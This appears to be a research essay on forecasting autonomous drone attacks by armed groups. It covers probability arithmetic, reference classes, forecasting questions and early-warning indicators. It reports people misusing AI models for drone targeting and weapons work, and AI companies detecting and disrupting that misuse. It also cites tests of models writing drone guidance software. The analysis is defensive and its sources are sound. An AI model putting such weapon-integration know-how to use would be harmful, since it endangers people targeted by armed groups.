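A government that had followed all of CNAS's advice on drones would not have been much better prepared for Mosul, Iraq, five months later. CNAS urged governments to think through the consequences of drones before a crisis, but most of its advice to the United States concerned how America used, explained and exported its own drones. It did not recommend protecting allied troops against armed hobby drones, although players in its own game had just used them as weapons.

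Hsu reports that by early 2017 American troops had helped Iraqi forces bring down at least a dozen drones. But the large measures, including the Pentagon's crash programme and DJI's no-fly zones, came after the bombing had begun. Israel had far longer to prepare, because the Hamas attack came seven years after Islamic State's first drone bombs.

The American response at home came earlier but was incomplete. By 2025, before any terrorist had carried out a successful drone attack in the country, Congress had given four federal departments the power to detect and stop threatening drones. Local police, who would probably arrive first, still lacked that power. The number of drones the National Football League counted entering restricted airspace over its stadiums during games rose from about a dozen in the 2017 season to 2,845 in 2023, partly because detection had improved.

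Successful warnings are also harder to recognise than failed ones. The authorities stopped six of the seven early plots that Rassler counted, and some investigators may have been looking for drones because they had been warned about them. If a warning leads police to prevent an attack, the original forecast looks wrong. Governments could help to show which warnings worked by recording which plots they stopped and what first alerted them. In 2016 Rassler asked the US government to keep a systematic catalogue of terrorists' drone use, which would have been a good start.

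## How can one estimate when the components will be enough?

Most earlier forecasts of autonomous attacks had no probability and no date, so it is hard to tell which assumption went wrong. A forecaster can avoid this by estimating first when all the components will be available, then how reliably they will work together, and then how often somebody will attack with them. The numbers in the worked examples below only illustrate the arithmetic and aren't estimates of the real risk.

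### The last component sets the date

If a machine needs all of its components, nobody can finish it before the last one arrives. Somebody then has to make the components work together, which also takes time:

> date of capability = arrival of the last component + integration delay

If three components are each 80 per cent likely to be available by the end of 2029, and their arrivals are independent, the chance of having all three by then is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent. If their arrivals are linked so that either all three arrive by then or none does, the chance rises to 80 per cent.

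The table extends the example to other years and adds an integration delay of two years.

| End of year | Each component available | All three available, if independent | System works, if independent | System works, if they move together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 13% | – | – |
| 2028 | 65% | 27% | – | – |
| 2029 | 80% | 51% | 13% | 50% |
| 2030 | 90% | 73% | 27% | 65% |
| 2031 | 95% | 86% | 51% | 80% |

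Each component has an even chance of arriving by the end of 2027. But if they are independent, the chance of having all three does not reach 50% until 2029, and the chance of a working system does not reach 50% until 2031. Asking experts for the median date of each component, taking the latest answer and adding two years would give 2029. That is too early because, with several uncertain components, at least one is likely to arrive after its median date.

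Progress in real components is probably somewhat correlated. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models and many of the cheapest drones and robots, so one export rule could delay several components at once. Progress in one component can also speed up another. For example, better AI coding models can help people improve robot software. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a theory of why some countries are so much richer than others, includes both effects, because a problem anywhere in a production chain can reduce output and links between firms multiply gains.

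Components that already exist have a probability of 100 per cent, so they add no uncertainty to the estimate. For a crude flying machine, the drone, the autopilot and the small vision model already exist, so most of the remaining uncertainty concerns integration and reliability. Even with hundreds of companies helping, Ukraine took about 15 to 24 months to go from demonstrating drones with machine vision to using them on a large scale, and an armed group would probably take longer.

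Scarce components still matter for walking robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) compares the world's supply of robot parts with what each kind of robot needs. Factories make seven billion cameras a year, far more than robots could use. But the supply of high-precision reducers, gears that lower a motor's speed to increase its turning force, would support only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, even if all the reducers went to humanoids. That is still about thirty times the number of humanoids made in 2025, so the shortage limits mass production but would hardly affect a group that wanted ten.

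### Why reliability can seem to jump

Suppose an attack has five consecutive stages and fails if any one of them fails. If the failures are independent, the chance of success is the product of the five success rates.

| Success rate of each stage | Success rate of all five together |
|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 98% | 90% |
| 99% | 95% |

Raising every stage from 90 to 98 per cent therefore adds 31 percentage points to the overall rate. The effect is larger in a machine with dozens of parts, like the one Brian Streem described.

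The curve is smooth, and the apparent jump comes from how people respond to it. A group may ignore a machine that fails four times in ten but adopt one that fails once in ten. If each stage's success rate rose by two percentage points a year, it would take four years to go from 90 to 98 per cent. Outsiders who counted only attacks might see none for most of that time and then several in quick succession.

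Stages also rarely improve at the same pace. If four stages each work 98 per cent of the time and the fifth works half the time, the machine succeeds on 46 per cent of attempts. Perfecting the first four would raise this only to 50 per cent, while raising the fifth to 90 per cent would give 83 per cent. An average of component quality would not show this difference, because it gives progress in every stage the same weight.

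The economist Michael Kremer developed a formal version of this idea to explain large differences in income between countries. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named the theory after the seals that malfunctioned in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. In Kremer's model, a worker's skill *q* is the share of a product's value that one can expect to survive that worker's task. Leaving out capital, expected output is:

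> output = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ × *n* × *B*

*n* is the number of tasks, and *B* is output per worker if nobody makes a mistake. Because the skills multiply, small differences in skill produce large differences in output. Better work on one task is worth more when the other tasks go well, so an excellent programmer adds little to a team that is bad at everything else. A foreign instructor or an AI model that improves work on several tasks at once could make much more difference.

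Kremer assumes that quantity can't replace quality within one production process, so two mediocre chefs can't do the work of one good one. But a firm can repeat the whole process as often as it likes, and an armed group can launch more drones. If each drone succeeds 10 per cent of the time and failures are independent, at least one of ten will succeed about 65 per cent of the time. Identical drones tend to fail for the same reasons, such as fog, so the real figure would be lower. A group with plenty of drones might still find autonomy useful well before any single drone was reliable.

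Kremer also considers production in which workers catch mistakes before wasting more effort on a defective product. A group can likewise test much of a machine before launch, so a forecaster should combine only the failure rates that remain after testing.

Adoption can also be sudden for economic reasons. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. Automating one task therefore changes the value of automating the rest, and it may be profitable to automate several at once even if the machines have improved smoothly. For drones, this suggests that terminal guidance could make human pilots more valuable for a while, since they could concentrate on finding targets. Groups might then keep their pilots longer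 than one would expect from the quality of the software, and replace them abruptly.

### Can anyone score integration?

Defence engineers have tried to measure integration directly. NASA devised technology readiness levels, which rate the maturity of a single technology. *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition* (Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues, 2009) argues that these levels can't show whether several technologies will work together. It gives the example of the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft NASA lost partly because two technologies that had each passed their own evaluations used different units of measurement.

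Their solution was to rate every connection between components on a nine-level scale of integration readiness, then combine these ratings with the components' own to get a system readiness level. In simplified form, the calculation divides each level by nine, multiplies each component's result by its connection's, and averages the products. A fully mature component with a connection at level three would contribute 1 × 0.33, or 0.33.

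Some of the same researchers had tested the integration scale on past cases, including the Mars Climate Orbiter, the Ariane 5 rocket and the Hubble Space Telescope. The scale picked out weak connections, while the older integration measures would have missed the root cause. But the researchers already knew what had gone wrong in each case, so this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

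*Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level* (Kujawski, 2013) points out a more basic problem with the combined score: the levels are only rankings, so arithmetic on them is meaningless. The step from level three to level four may be much harder than the step from eight to nine. An average can also be fairly high when one essential connection doesn't work at all.

Forecasters should therefore use the checklist without the score. For each connection, they can ask whether anyone has made it work, under what conditions and with how much skill. Connections can be difficult to make, as in the robot dog experiment, where the team without Claude got stuck connecting to the robot. *On the Horizon*, a March 2025 Combating Terrorism Center article by Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage, similarly separates changes in a drone's components from changes in the whole system.

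### From a working machine to an attack

A reliable machine harms nobody until somebody uses it. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is:

> capable groups × chance that each tries × chance that an attempt succeeds

If 200 groups are capable of an attack, each has a 1 per cent chance of trying in a given year, and each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks is 200 × 0.01 × 0.5, or one a year. Some years would have two or more and others none, so a successful attack in any given year isn't certain. If the groups act independently, the chance of at least one in a year is about 1 − *e*^(−λ), where λ is the expected number. When λ is 1, the chance is 63 per cent. Halving any of the three factors halves λ and lowers the chance to 39 per cent.

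Security analysts already multiply factors in this way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* uses a familiar national security formula in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence. The calculation above roughly covers threat and vulnerability but leaves out consequence, or how bad each attack would be.

Some of the three factors are more uncertain than others. If the chance of success is plausibly between 20 and 80 per cent, the yearly chance of an attack ranges from 33 to 80 per cent. But the chance that a group tries could easily be 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent, which would make an attack 10 per cent likely or almost certain. Better evidence about what groups want would therefore improve the forecast more than evidence about how well the machines work. The factors also affect one another, because a group is more likely to try a weapon that it expects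 to work.

Independence is a doubtful assumption here too, because groups watch and copy one another. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that no group sees any point in autonomy, and a 50 per cent chance that interest is strong enough to produce an average of two attacks a year. The expected number is still one, but the chance of at least one attack in a year falls from 63 to 43 per cent.

Estimating the chance of a proven attack between 2027 and 2031, the question posed earlier, combines these steps with a fourth factor, the chance that investigators can prove an attack. If they can prove half of the successful attacks, the expected number of proven ones is 0.5 a year. Assuming attacks start at this rate as soon as a working system exists, the dates in the first table give a 14 per cent chance of a proven attack by the end of 2031 if the components arrive independently and a 38 per cent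 chance if they move together. Two forecasters who agree about every component and every group could therefore differ by 24 percentage points because they disagree about whether the components arrive independently.

### Cost curves

Cost curves can help estimate when a component will become affordable. Wright's law, which goes back to a 1930s study of aircraft costs, holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total ever produced doubles. The main alternative is a generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

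The two give nearly the same answer when production grows steadily. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16 million drones in 2025 and that output doubles every 33 months. If the total ever produced doubles at the same pace, and each doubling cuts costs by an illustrative 20 per cent, prices fall by about 8 per cent a year. DJI's entry price has fallen at a similar rate, 10 per cent a year.

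The laws give different forecasts when demand suddenly rises. Denain and Rivière think a large enough shock could shorten the doubling time for drones to between 10 and 16 months. If prices still fell by 20 per cent with each doubling, as under Wright's law, they would then fall by 15 to 23 per cent a year, while under a fixed yearly trend they would still fall by 8 per cent.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the errors of the two laws. In the vast majority of cases the errors had the same sign and a similar size, and Wright's law did only slightly better. A forecaster gains little from choosing Wright's law over the simpler one unless production is about to speed up or slow down. Cost curves are also of limited use when a machine's software is free and many groups can already afford its hardware, and they can't show whether the machine works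 in conditions such as smoke.

### Reference classes

A reference class is a set of similar past cases from which a forecaster draws a starting estimate. Denain and Rivière used one to estimate how fast robot production could grow if demand surged. They looked at cases such as American fighter plane production in the Second World War and concluded that, in the most comparable cases, such shocks multiply the yearly growth factor by about 1.4 to 2.2. Their estimate from the historical cases was 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, but after checking it against factory construction times and the supply of parts, they considered only 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable.

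FPV drones, the case closest to this subject, don't fit their range. By their own figures, world production was growing 1.11-fold a year before the war in Ukraine and 1.32-fold a year afterwards, so the growth factor rose only about 1.2-fold. Forecasters who apply the whole range to drones may be relying too much on wartime tanks and aircraft.

The estimated chance that a group tries something new depends even more on the choice of reference class. By July 2026, four Sahelian groups together had about seven group-years of drone attacks, and one had carried out a mass drone attack. That suggests each group has roughly a 15 per cent chance per year of adopting an ambitious new technique. But ACLED counted 469 groups worldwide that had used drones in attacks over five years, and nobody has documented an autonomous attack by any of them. Even if each group was active for only two years, that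 makes more than 900 group-years without a documented case, which suggests a rate well under 1 per cent per year.

Neither class is right for 2030. The Sahelian groups used human pilots, and a single attack is very weak evidence. Most of the 469 groups had no reliable autonomous machine to try, so their record reflects lack of capability as well as lack of interest. A forecaster should probably start between the two rates and expect the figure to rise as machines improve. Historical lags also need care, since printed guns spread much more slowly than hobby drones.

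In RUSI's assessment, O'Neill and colleagues think that advanced conventional weapons still have an edge over simple autonomous ones in many areas, though this may change as the technology proves itself. Their view is a reason to start with a low probability that the components are enough.

### Asking experts

When there are few past cases, forecasters often ask experts for probabilities. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI between 2025 and 2030, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). The experts estimated a 21 per cent chance of catastrophe from the category combining AI-aided weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts".

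Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and members of the public. Respondents estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62 per cent, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both thought it had a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031 and an even chance by 2035.

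Multiplying the experts' answers gives about 16 per cent by 2031 and 31 per cent by 2035. These figures are approximate because they combine medians, but they are still hard to reconcile with the MIT survey. Its experts gave a higher probability, even though their question covered a single category of events, a shorter period and a death toll threshold 20,000 times higher. The "intangible impacts" might explain part of the gap, as might differences in respondents and wording. Neither survey isolates non-state groups or robots, so neither gives the probability a forecaster needs here. The Forecasting Research Institute found that respondents most often expected errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems, and ranked deliberate weaponisation by people lower.

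An expert survey would be more useful if it asked about each step separately. Robotics engineers could estimate reliability, and people who study armed groups could estimate how many of those groups would try. Few experts know both subjects well, so most would have to guess at part of the answer to a single question about catastrophe.

### Live forecasting questions

Forecasting tournaments ask many people for probabilities and score them once the outcome is known. In *Will someone in the U.S. be killed by a drone before 2018* (2018), a question on the public forecasting website Metaculus, 194 forecasters gave a 15 per cent chance of such a death by the end of 2018, and none occurred. Another Metaculus question, *Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025?*, closed at 38 per cent with 124 forecasters and resolved "no" in January 2025. The forecasts earned Brier scores of 0.02 and 0.14, where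 lower is better. Two results can't establish whether the forecasters were well calibrated, because an event with a 38 per cent chance usually doesn't happen.

The open question closest to this subject is Wombat's *Will "slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict*, also on Metaculus, with a deadline of 2035. The combined forecast was 68 per cent around late 2024 and 80 per cent in October 2025. Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?*, published after April 2026, gives the most recent figure, 75 per cent.

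| Question | Forecast | Date and number of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Slaughterbots kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035 | 75% | 2026, after April; number not given (Founders Pledge) |
| A drone terrorist attack injures or kills someone in the United States before 2026 | 4% | October 2025; 91 (Metaculus) |
| A G20 country fields lethal weapons with full autonomy | Median May 2031 | 2025 or later; 17 |
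| A fully autonomous military drone costs less than $1,000 by 2028 | 66% | Undated; very thin trading |

The 75 per cent is different from the chance of an attack by an armed group. A government that used such weapons against its own citizens could presumably also make the answer "yes". An attack by JNIM on Malian troops would probably not count, because it would be part of a military conflict.

The figure also looks too high next to the expert survey. AI experts and superforecasters gave about 31 and 35 per cent respectively for any AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2035. If both questions are about a single event, one kind of event can't be more likely than all kinds together. The Metaculus question may cover total deaths from several attacks, which would narrow the gap. Otherwise the lower figures deserve more weight, because the two separate expert groups in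 the survey roughly agreed, while the Metaculus forecast had only 59 forecasters in October 2025.

The other live forecasts need similar caution. The forecast chance of a drone attack in the United States fell from 20 per cent to 4 per cent, at least partly because less time remained for one to happen. For another Metaculus question (2025), on when a G20 country will field fully autonomous lethal weapons, the middle half of the forecast runs from April 2029 to July 2037, although some analysts think that Russia, a G20 member, has already fielded such a system. The market *Will a fully autonomous military drone cost less than $1000 by 2028?* uses play money, and a few traders could move its price substantially.

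Questions about autonomous weapons are also hard to settle. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* (2021) depended on an official statement that a drone had found and attacked a person without human intervention. An administrator later voided the question, so no forecasts were scored.

### Objections and replies

A group may not need the component that a forecaster is waiting for. In robotics, for example, Denain and Rivière mention that Physical Intelligence achieved precise work with simple grippers because better software made up for the hardware. The last-component model can allow for this by giving each possible design its own last component. The capability then arrives when the first design is finished. If one design has a 51 per cent chance of being ready by some year and an independent, simpler one has a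 30 per cent chance, the chance that at least one is ready is 66 per cent. A forecaster should also allow for designs that nobody has thought of. But a simpler design counts only if it does what the question requires. A drone on a fibre-optic cable would not count in a forecast of autonomous targeting, for example, because it does not choose its own target.

Better defences can also raise the performance an attacker needs. An estimate can account for this by treating the defence as another stage in the chain. Suppose a machine's reliability rises from 59 to 77 per cent while the share of machines that get past defences falls from 80 to 50 per cent. The overall success rate then falls from 47 to 39 per cent. Some defences, such as jamming, also increase the demand for autonomy. An attacker can look for a place without defences, so the average level of protection is a poor guide to the chance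 that at least one attack succeeds.

Scarce data are a more stubborn problem. *Risk Factors in Terrorist Use of Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues, 2025) found no recorded drone attack in the United States, and there is no documented autonomous attack by an armed group anywhere. This absence is only weak evidence that none will happen soon. Under a simple rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, after *n* years without an event, the chance of at least one in the next *m* years is *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1). Counting from 2016, when Islamic State began bombing with hobby drones, gives ten years without an autonomous attack and a 31 per cent chance of one in the next five. Counting from 2020, the year of the Libyan case, gives six years and a 42 per cent chance. Both starting points are defensible, so a forecast should give a range.

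Dividing the forecast into steps helps because some steps have more data than the final event. Researchers can test reliability hundreds of times and count the groups that adopted other new weapons, though they can't observe most failed attempts. The forecast should show which inputs were measured and which were guessed. A forecaster who has guessed the chance that groups will try shouldn't publish an answer to the nearest percentage point.

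A published forecast can be an information hazard, which is true information that may help somebody cause harm. A group might learn from a detailed forecast which component it still needs, which design is closest to working or which places have weak defences. A high probability might also make an autonomous attack seem more achievable or prestigious. But outsiders can't correct a secret forecast, and a vague public warning is hard to score for accuracy.

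The technical breakdown is usually the most dangerous part of a forecast to publish, and readers rarely need it to judge the result. A forecaster can publish the question, the overall probability, the date and the broad reasons for uncertainty, and give the detailed list of bottlenecks only to reviewers who need to check it. Public prices and release dates add little risk, but an untested suggestion for getting round a missing component adds much more. The public forecast should leave out such suggestions, even if that makes the probability harder to justify.

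## Which indicators would give early warning?

Model releases and drone prices are easy to watch, but they are weak evidence that an armed group will soon attack with a machine that chooses its own target, because most of the components are already cheap or free. Better evidence would be that people without specialist training can make the components work together, or that a capable group has started trying to. Nobody yet measures either regularly.

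### What makes an indicator useful?

A leading indicator is a sign that tends to change before the threshold event occurs. It has to change early enough for someone to act, be visible to outsiders, and be much more likely to appear when the threshold is near than when it isn't.

Islamic State's use of camera drones was an early sign that it might attack with drones. The group flew them for 26 months before one of its drones killed anybody, which was long enough for defenders to buy equipment and train troops. Its video announcing a bombing campaign gave no early warning, because the bombing had already begun.

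The last requirement is the easiest to neglect, and a little arithmetic shows why it matters. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the threshold is near. A certain sign appears 60 per cent of the time when it is near and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't. In 100 such situations, the threshold would be near in ten, and the sign would appear in six of those. It would also appear in 18 of the other 90. The threshold is therefore near in six of the 24 situations with the sign:

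> (0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 25%

A second, independent sign of the same strength raises the probability to 50 per cent. A sign that appears 95 per cent of the time when the threshold is near and 90 per cent of the time when it isn't raises the probability only from 10 to 10.5 per cent. Cheap drones in shops might be such a sign.

A second report based on the same source adds no evidence. Many newspaper stories about the Kargu-2 in Libya relied on one passage in a UN report. If each independent sign triples the odds, a forecaster who starts at 10 per cent and counts three such stories separately would reach 75 per cent, when the evidence supports only 25.

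The absence of a sign is also evidence, but it is weaker evidence when observers could have missed the sign. In the example, if the sign doesn't appear and observers would have noticed it, the probability falls from 10 to about 5 per cent. If they notice only half of its appearances, not seeing it lowers the probability only to 8 per cent, while a sighting still raises it to 25.

### Which signs would change a forecast most?

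Even a strong sign is a poor indicator if it rarely appears. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) measured indicators by their "value of information", which is how much a forecaster expects to change their forecast after learning the answer to a question, given how likely each answer is. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, and asked which events would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters judged how much each would matter.

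In a comparison of questions that would resolve by 2030, a subset of those from the interviews was on average nine times more informative than the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The popular questions were often about events that mattered in themselves, and nobody had chosen them as signs of something else.

The study's sample of eight forecasters is very small, and it measured what they thought would change their minds, not whether the signs come before the events they are meant to predict. Even the best question scored 6.3 per cent of the maximum on the study's scale. The method is still worth copying because it makes people say in advance what they would expect to see. For commodity autonomy, the people to interview would be drone engineers, investigators who examine wreckage, and researchers who study armed groups.

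The most valuable indicator also depends on the decision being made. In their simulation of attacks on bases, mines and pipelines, Lyammouri and Milnes found that the largest source of uncertainty about a site's losses was how often it would be attacked. A base commander in Mali would therefore gain more from an accurate count of local attacks than from any news about AI models.

### Five places to look

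In *Anticipating Future Directions of Tech-Enabled Terror*, Rassler and al-'Ubaydi (2021) describe five "windows" on how terrorists may use new technology: failed experiments, defensive innovation, imitation of states, hobbyist innovation, and improvements to commercial products. They advise analysts to first map past interest in a technology across groups, ideologies and places, and then add what they learn from each window.

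Failed experiments matter because an idea that a group couldn't make work ten years ago may be practical with today's technology. Islamic State's manufacturing committee is an obvious place to look for them, but Rassler and al-'Ubaydi note that little information about it is public. In one known experiment, a network that supplied the group bought plans for a jet engine from an American company in 2015, and two years later investigators found a finished engine in Mosul.

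A group that works on defenses against a technology may later use that technology to attack. In 2012 researchers at the Combating Terrorism Center noticed that jihadists discussing online how to counter American armed drones were also collecting ideas for using drones themselves. This prompted the researchers to map every known case of terrorist interest in drones, so they had been studying the subject for years when an Islamic State drone first killed someone.

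Armed groups also make their own versions of weapons that states use against them. Islamic State's quadcopters were a crude version of American armed drones. Rassler and al-'Ubaydi thought the next weapon to be copied might be the remote-controlled machine gun that reportedly killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in 2020, since Islamic State had already shown a remotely operated rifle in a 2017 video. They expected any copy to be simpler than the original. For autonomy, the armies to watch are Russia's and Ukraine's. If either began to use machine targeting routinely, armed groups would have an example to follow and more reason to try it.

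Improvements to commercial products are the easiest indicator to track, because companies advertise them. In 2021 DJI released an FPV drone that flew at 89 miles an hour, cost $1,200 and had a button that helped beginners by making it stop and hover. Rassler and al-'Ubaydi singled it out as a danger that year. Within about four years, armed groups in the Sahel were flying FPV drones, though not necessarily that model.

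### What hobbyists showed in 2008

In 2008 a hobbyist named Jim Simmons posted a video of a remote-controlled helicopter firing a handgun. Seven years later a teenager in Connecticut posted a video of a quadcopter doing the same. The first killing by an Islamic State drone came in 2016. Rassler and al-'Ubaydi call Simmons's flight a "leading-edge indicator" of what terrorists would later do.

The first video was early but a poor guide to timing. A forecaster who expected an attack within two years of it would have been wrong in 2010, and wrong again each time they renewed the forecast until about 2014. It also suggested the wrong weapon, since Islamic State's drones carried bombs rather than guns. The second video came out only a year before the killing. By then the group had been flying camera drones for some time, and those flights were better evidence.

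Rassler and al-'Ubaydi also chose the case knowing what happened later. To tell whether hobbyist videos predict attacks, we would need to know how many alarming ones were not followed by an attack. The Connecticut teenager also attached a home-made flamethrower to a drone and roasted a turkey with it. Rassler and al-'Ubaydi give no example of terrorists copying that. If hobbyists film dozens of such machines for every one that an armed group adopts, another video should hardly change a forecast.

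Supporters of Islamic State and al-Qaeda have followed hobbyists' Telegram channels about remote-controlled aircraft, which is some evidence that extremists pay attention to what hobbyists are doing. A demonstration that extremists share and discuss is therefore a stronger warning sign than a demonstration alone.

The map of past interest has a similar limit. It would have helped a government identify the right dangers, but not predict which would occur or when. Rassler and al-'Ubaydi write that by mid-2014 it would have shown terrorists interested in arming drones, running drone programmes, flying across borders, intercepting other people's drone video, and spreading chemical or biological agents. Islamic State did arm drones and run a large programme, but no group is known to have caused mass casualties with chemicals from a drone.

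Forecasters of autonomous attacks have mostly been able to imagine them but have struggled to predict when they would happen. The windows are a good remedy for failing to think of the danger at all, which is what experts have long worried about most. Ruberry, reporting new warnings about AI and drones in September 2026, recalls that the 9/11 Commission lamented a "failure of imagination".

### Scale, speed and range

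Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage offer a more structured list in their Capability-Impact Framework, which they published with their 2025 forecast of another burst of drone terrorism. It follows three capabilities of drones, each with two parts:

| Capability | In the machines | In how people use them |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Cheaper mass production | How many drones a group launches, and how often |
| Speed | How fast the drone flies | How quickly people or software decide |
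| Range | How far the drone flies | How far away the operator can be |

The framework charts advances in these capabilities by their impact and their potential for surprise. Two trends shown around the chart affect the whole system. Capable drones are getting cheaper, and they are getting easier to use. These trends reinforce one another. For example, lower prices let a group buy more drones, and ease of use lets it fly them without waiting to train expert pilots.

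The framework separates changes that people often lump together as "better drones". It would have helped an analyst notice that JNIM was carrying out more attacks without showing a new technique, because only one part of scale had changed.

The framework is less useful as a warning system. It has no units, dates or thresholds for action. All its arrows show barriers falling, so it has no obvious place for setbacks, such as a lost workshop or a better defence. It presents autonomy mainly as a way to speed up decisions, although the main benefit for an armed group may be needing fewer pilots. It also leaves out whether the components work reliably together and whether the group wants them, which are probably the two largest uncertainties about autonomous attacks.

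As a more practical indicator, Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage, in the discussion around the framework, advise counterterrorism officials to look for groups patient enough to stockpile drones instead of using them soon after buying them. If outsiders can count only a group's attacks, one that is saving its drones looks much like one that has few, so telling them apart requires evidence about purchases.

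Even evidence about purchases may be incomplete. Rassler told ADF that the Houthis' interest in hydrogen fuel cells, which could keep drones in the air for longer, was among the "warning signs of the places conflicts could go in the Sahel". Investigators who examined a cargo bound for the Houthis in 2024 found what they believed were parts of such a system, but not its core. The find was good evidence that the Houthis wanted fuel-cell drones, but it was much weaker evidence that they could fly them.

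### What AI companies can see

Companies that run AI models on their own servers can sometimes see a weapons project before anyone uses the weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Six concerned conventional weapons, with three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the context makes clear the Yemeni case involved the Houthis.

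The most relevant case is a small team in Russia that began work in mid-May 2026 on software for a swarm of armed FPV drones. The team designed the software to choose targets, including people, and attack them without human approval. Anthropic reports that the team tested it in simulation and on electronic hardware, but reports no flight tests. Anthropic thinks the team were freelancers and not part of the Russian state. They claimed to have state funding, but Anthropic couldn't verify this.

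This is unusually direct evidence that people outside a state institution have tried to integrate machine targeting. It also became public unusually quickly, about four months after the project began, compared with two years for the reported Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar. It doesn't show that an armed group can do the same, because the team had specialist skills and apparent ties to a university with a federal research centre, and may have been working towards a sale to the Russian army.

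In the Yemeni case, a team test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours was asking Claude what had gone wrong. An AI company can learn of a failed experiment from these questions. Outside investigators usually learn about such programmes from recovered hardware, which may reach them years later.

But these reports don't measure how common such projects are. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so a rise from six cases in one report to ten in the next could reflect more misuse, better detection or a different choice of examples. OpenAI (2025) gives a larger total, more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024, but that total includes scams and covert influence operations. OpenAI also reports that it mostly sees people using AI to speed up old methods, not to gain new abilities.

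An AI company sees only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious activity is "seldom limited to one platform" and that one operation may use several models. In Anthropic's cases, the Yemeni team already had simulation tools that worked offline, and one Chinese user ran another model on an internal network. Misuse is also hard to detect when each request looks innocent by itself, as Anthropic found with a Russian buyer of military and civilian goods.

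As open-weight models improve, people with something to hide have less reason to use a service that can ban them, so reported cases could fall while the danger rises. A long period with few reported cases is not reassuring without separate evidence about what people do with open models.

The best-known case before 2026 was much less secret. In January 2025 OpenAI cut off a developer who had connected its voice software to a motorised rifle mount. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* describes a widely shared video in which the developer spoke commands and the mount aimed and fired at nearby walls. Tangermann's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* reports that OpenAI said it "proactively identified this violation" and told the developer to stop.

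The gun mount was weaker evidence of autonomy than it looked, because a person said when to fire and in roughly which direction. The model interpreted these commands but did not find a target. The case does show that one hobbyist could integrate a commercial AI model with a weapon. It is poor evidence that companies would catch a developer who posted no video, because outsiders can't tell how much the publicity helped OpenAI find this developer.

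### Tests that don't depend on catching anyone

Researchers can also measure what models can do without waiting for someone to misuse them. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes simulated tests in which models wrote flight software for a small drone. In one test, the software had to guide the drone towards a marked vehicle in the final phase of flight.

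Across nine settings, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 20 per cent of launches, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model, succeeded on 1.6 per cent. On the easiest setting, Opus 5 succeeded on 80 per cent and Kimi K3 on 15 per cent. None of the models succeeded consistently on the hardest settings. Kimi K3 came much closer to the leading models on the easiest versions of two other flight tasks.

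The large performance gap is a reason not to apply the four-month average lag of open-weight models to every skill. Even the best model fails most launches, so the test can track progress for some time, unlike benchmarks on which models already score near the maximum.

Anthropic acknowledges that a simulation can't show whether the software would work on a real aircraft. But the models worked without the internet or human help, so Anthropic treats the results as a minimum. The open-weight figure is probably already out of date, because Moonshot released the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

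### A short indicator table

A monitoring programme would need a few measures it could repeat the same way every few months. The action levels below are judgements, and a government should adjust them as it learns how often each produces a false alarm.

| Group | Indicator | Data source | Current reading | Level that should prompt action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | Lag of open-weight models | Epoch AI's index | Four months on average in early 2026 | Under two months for half a year |
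| Components | Reliability of free vision models in smoke, poor light and clutter | Public tests on harmless objects | No regular series | 90 per cent correct in all three conditions |
| Integration | Best open-weight score on simulated drone guidance | Anthropic | 1.6 per cent in September 2026 | 20 per cent, the best closed model's score |
| Integration | Novice teams that can make a machine find and follow a marked object | Trials on a closed range, with open software and a fixed budget | No published trial | Half of the teams succeed |
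| Actors | Attempts at machine targeting outside state programmes | UN panels, wreckage investigators, AI companies | One freelance team disrupted (Anthropic); no proven attack by an armed group | Two unconnected attempts in a year, or one recovered machine |
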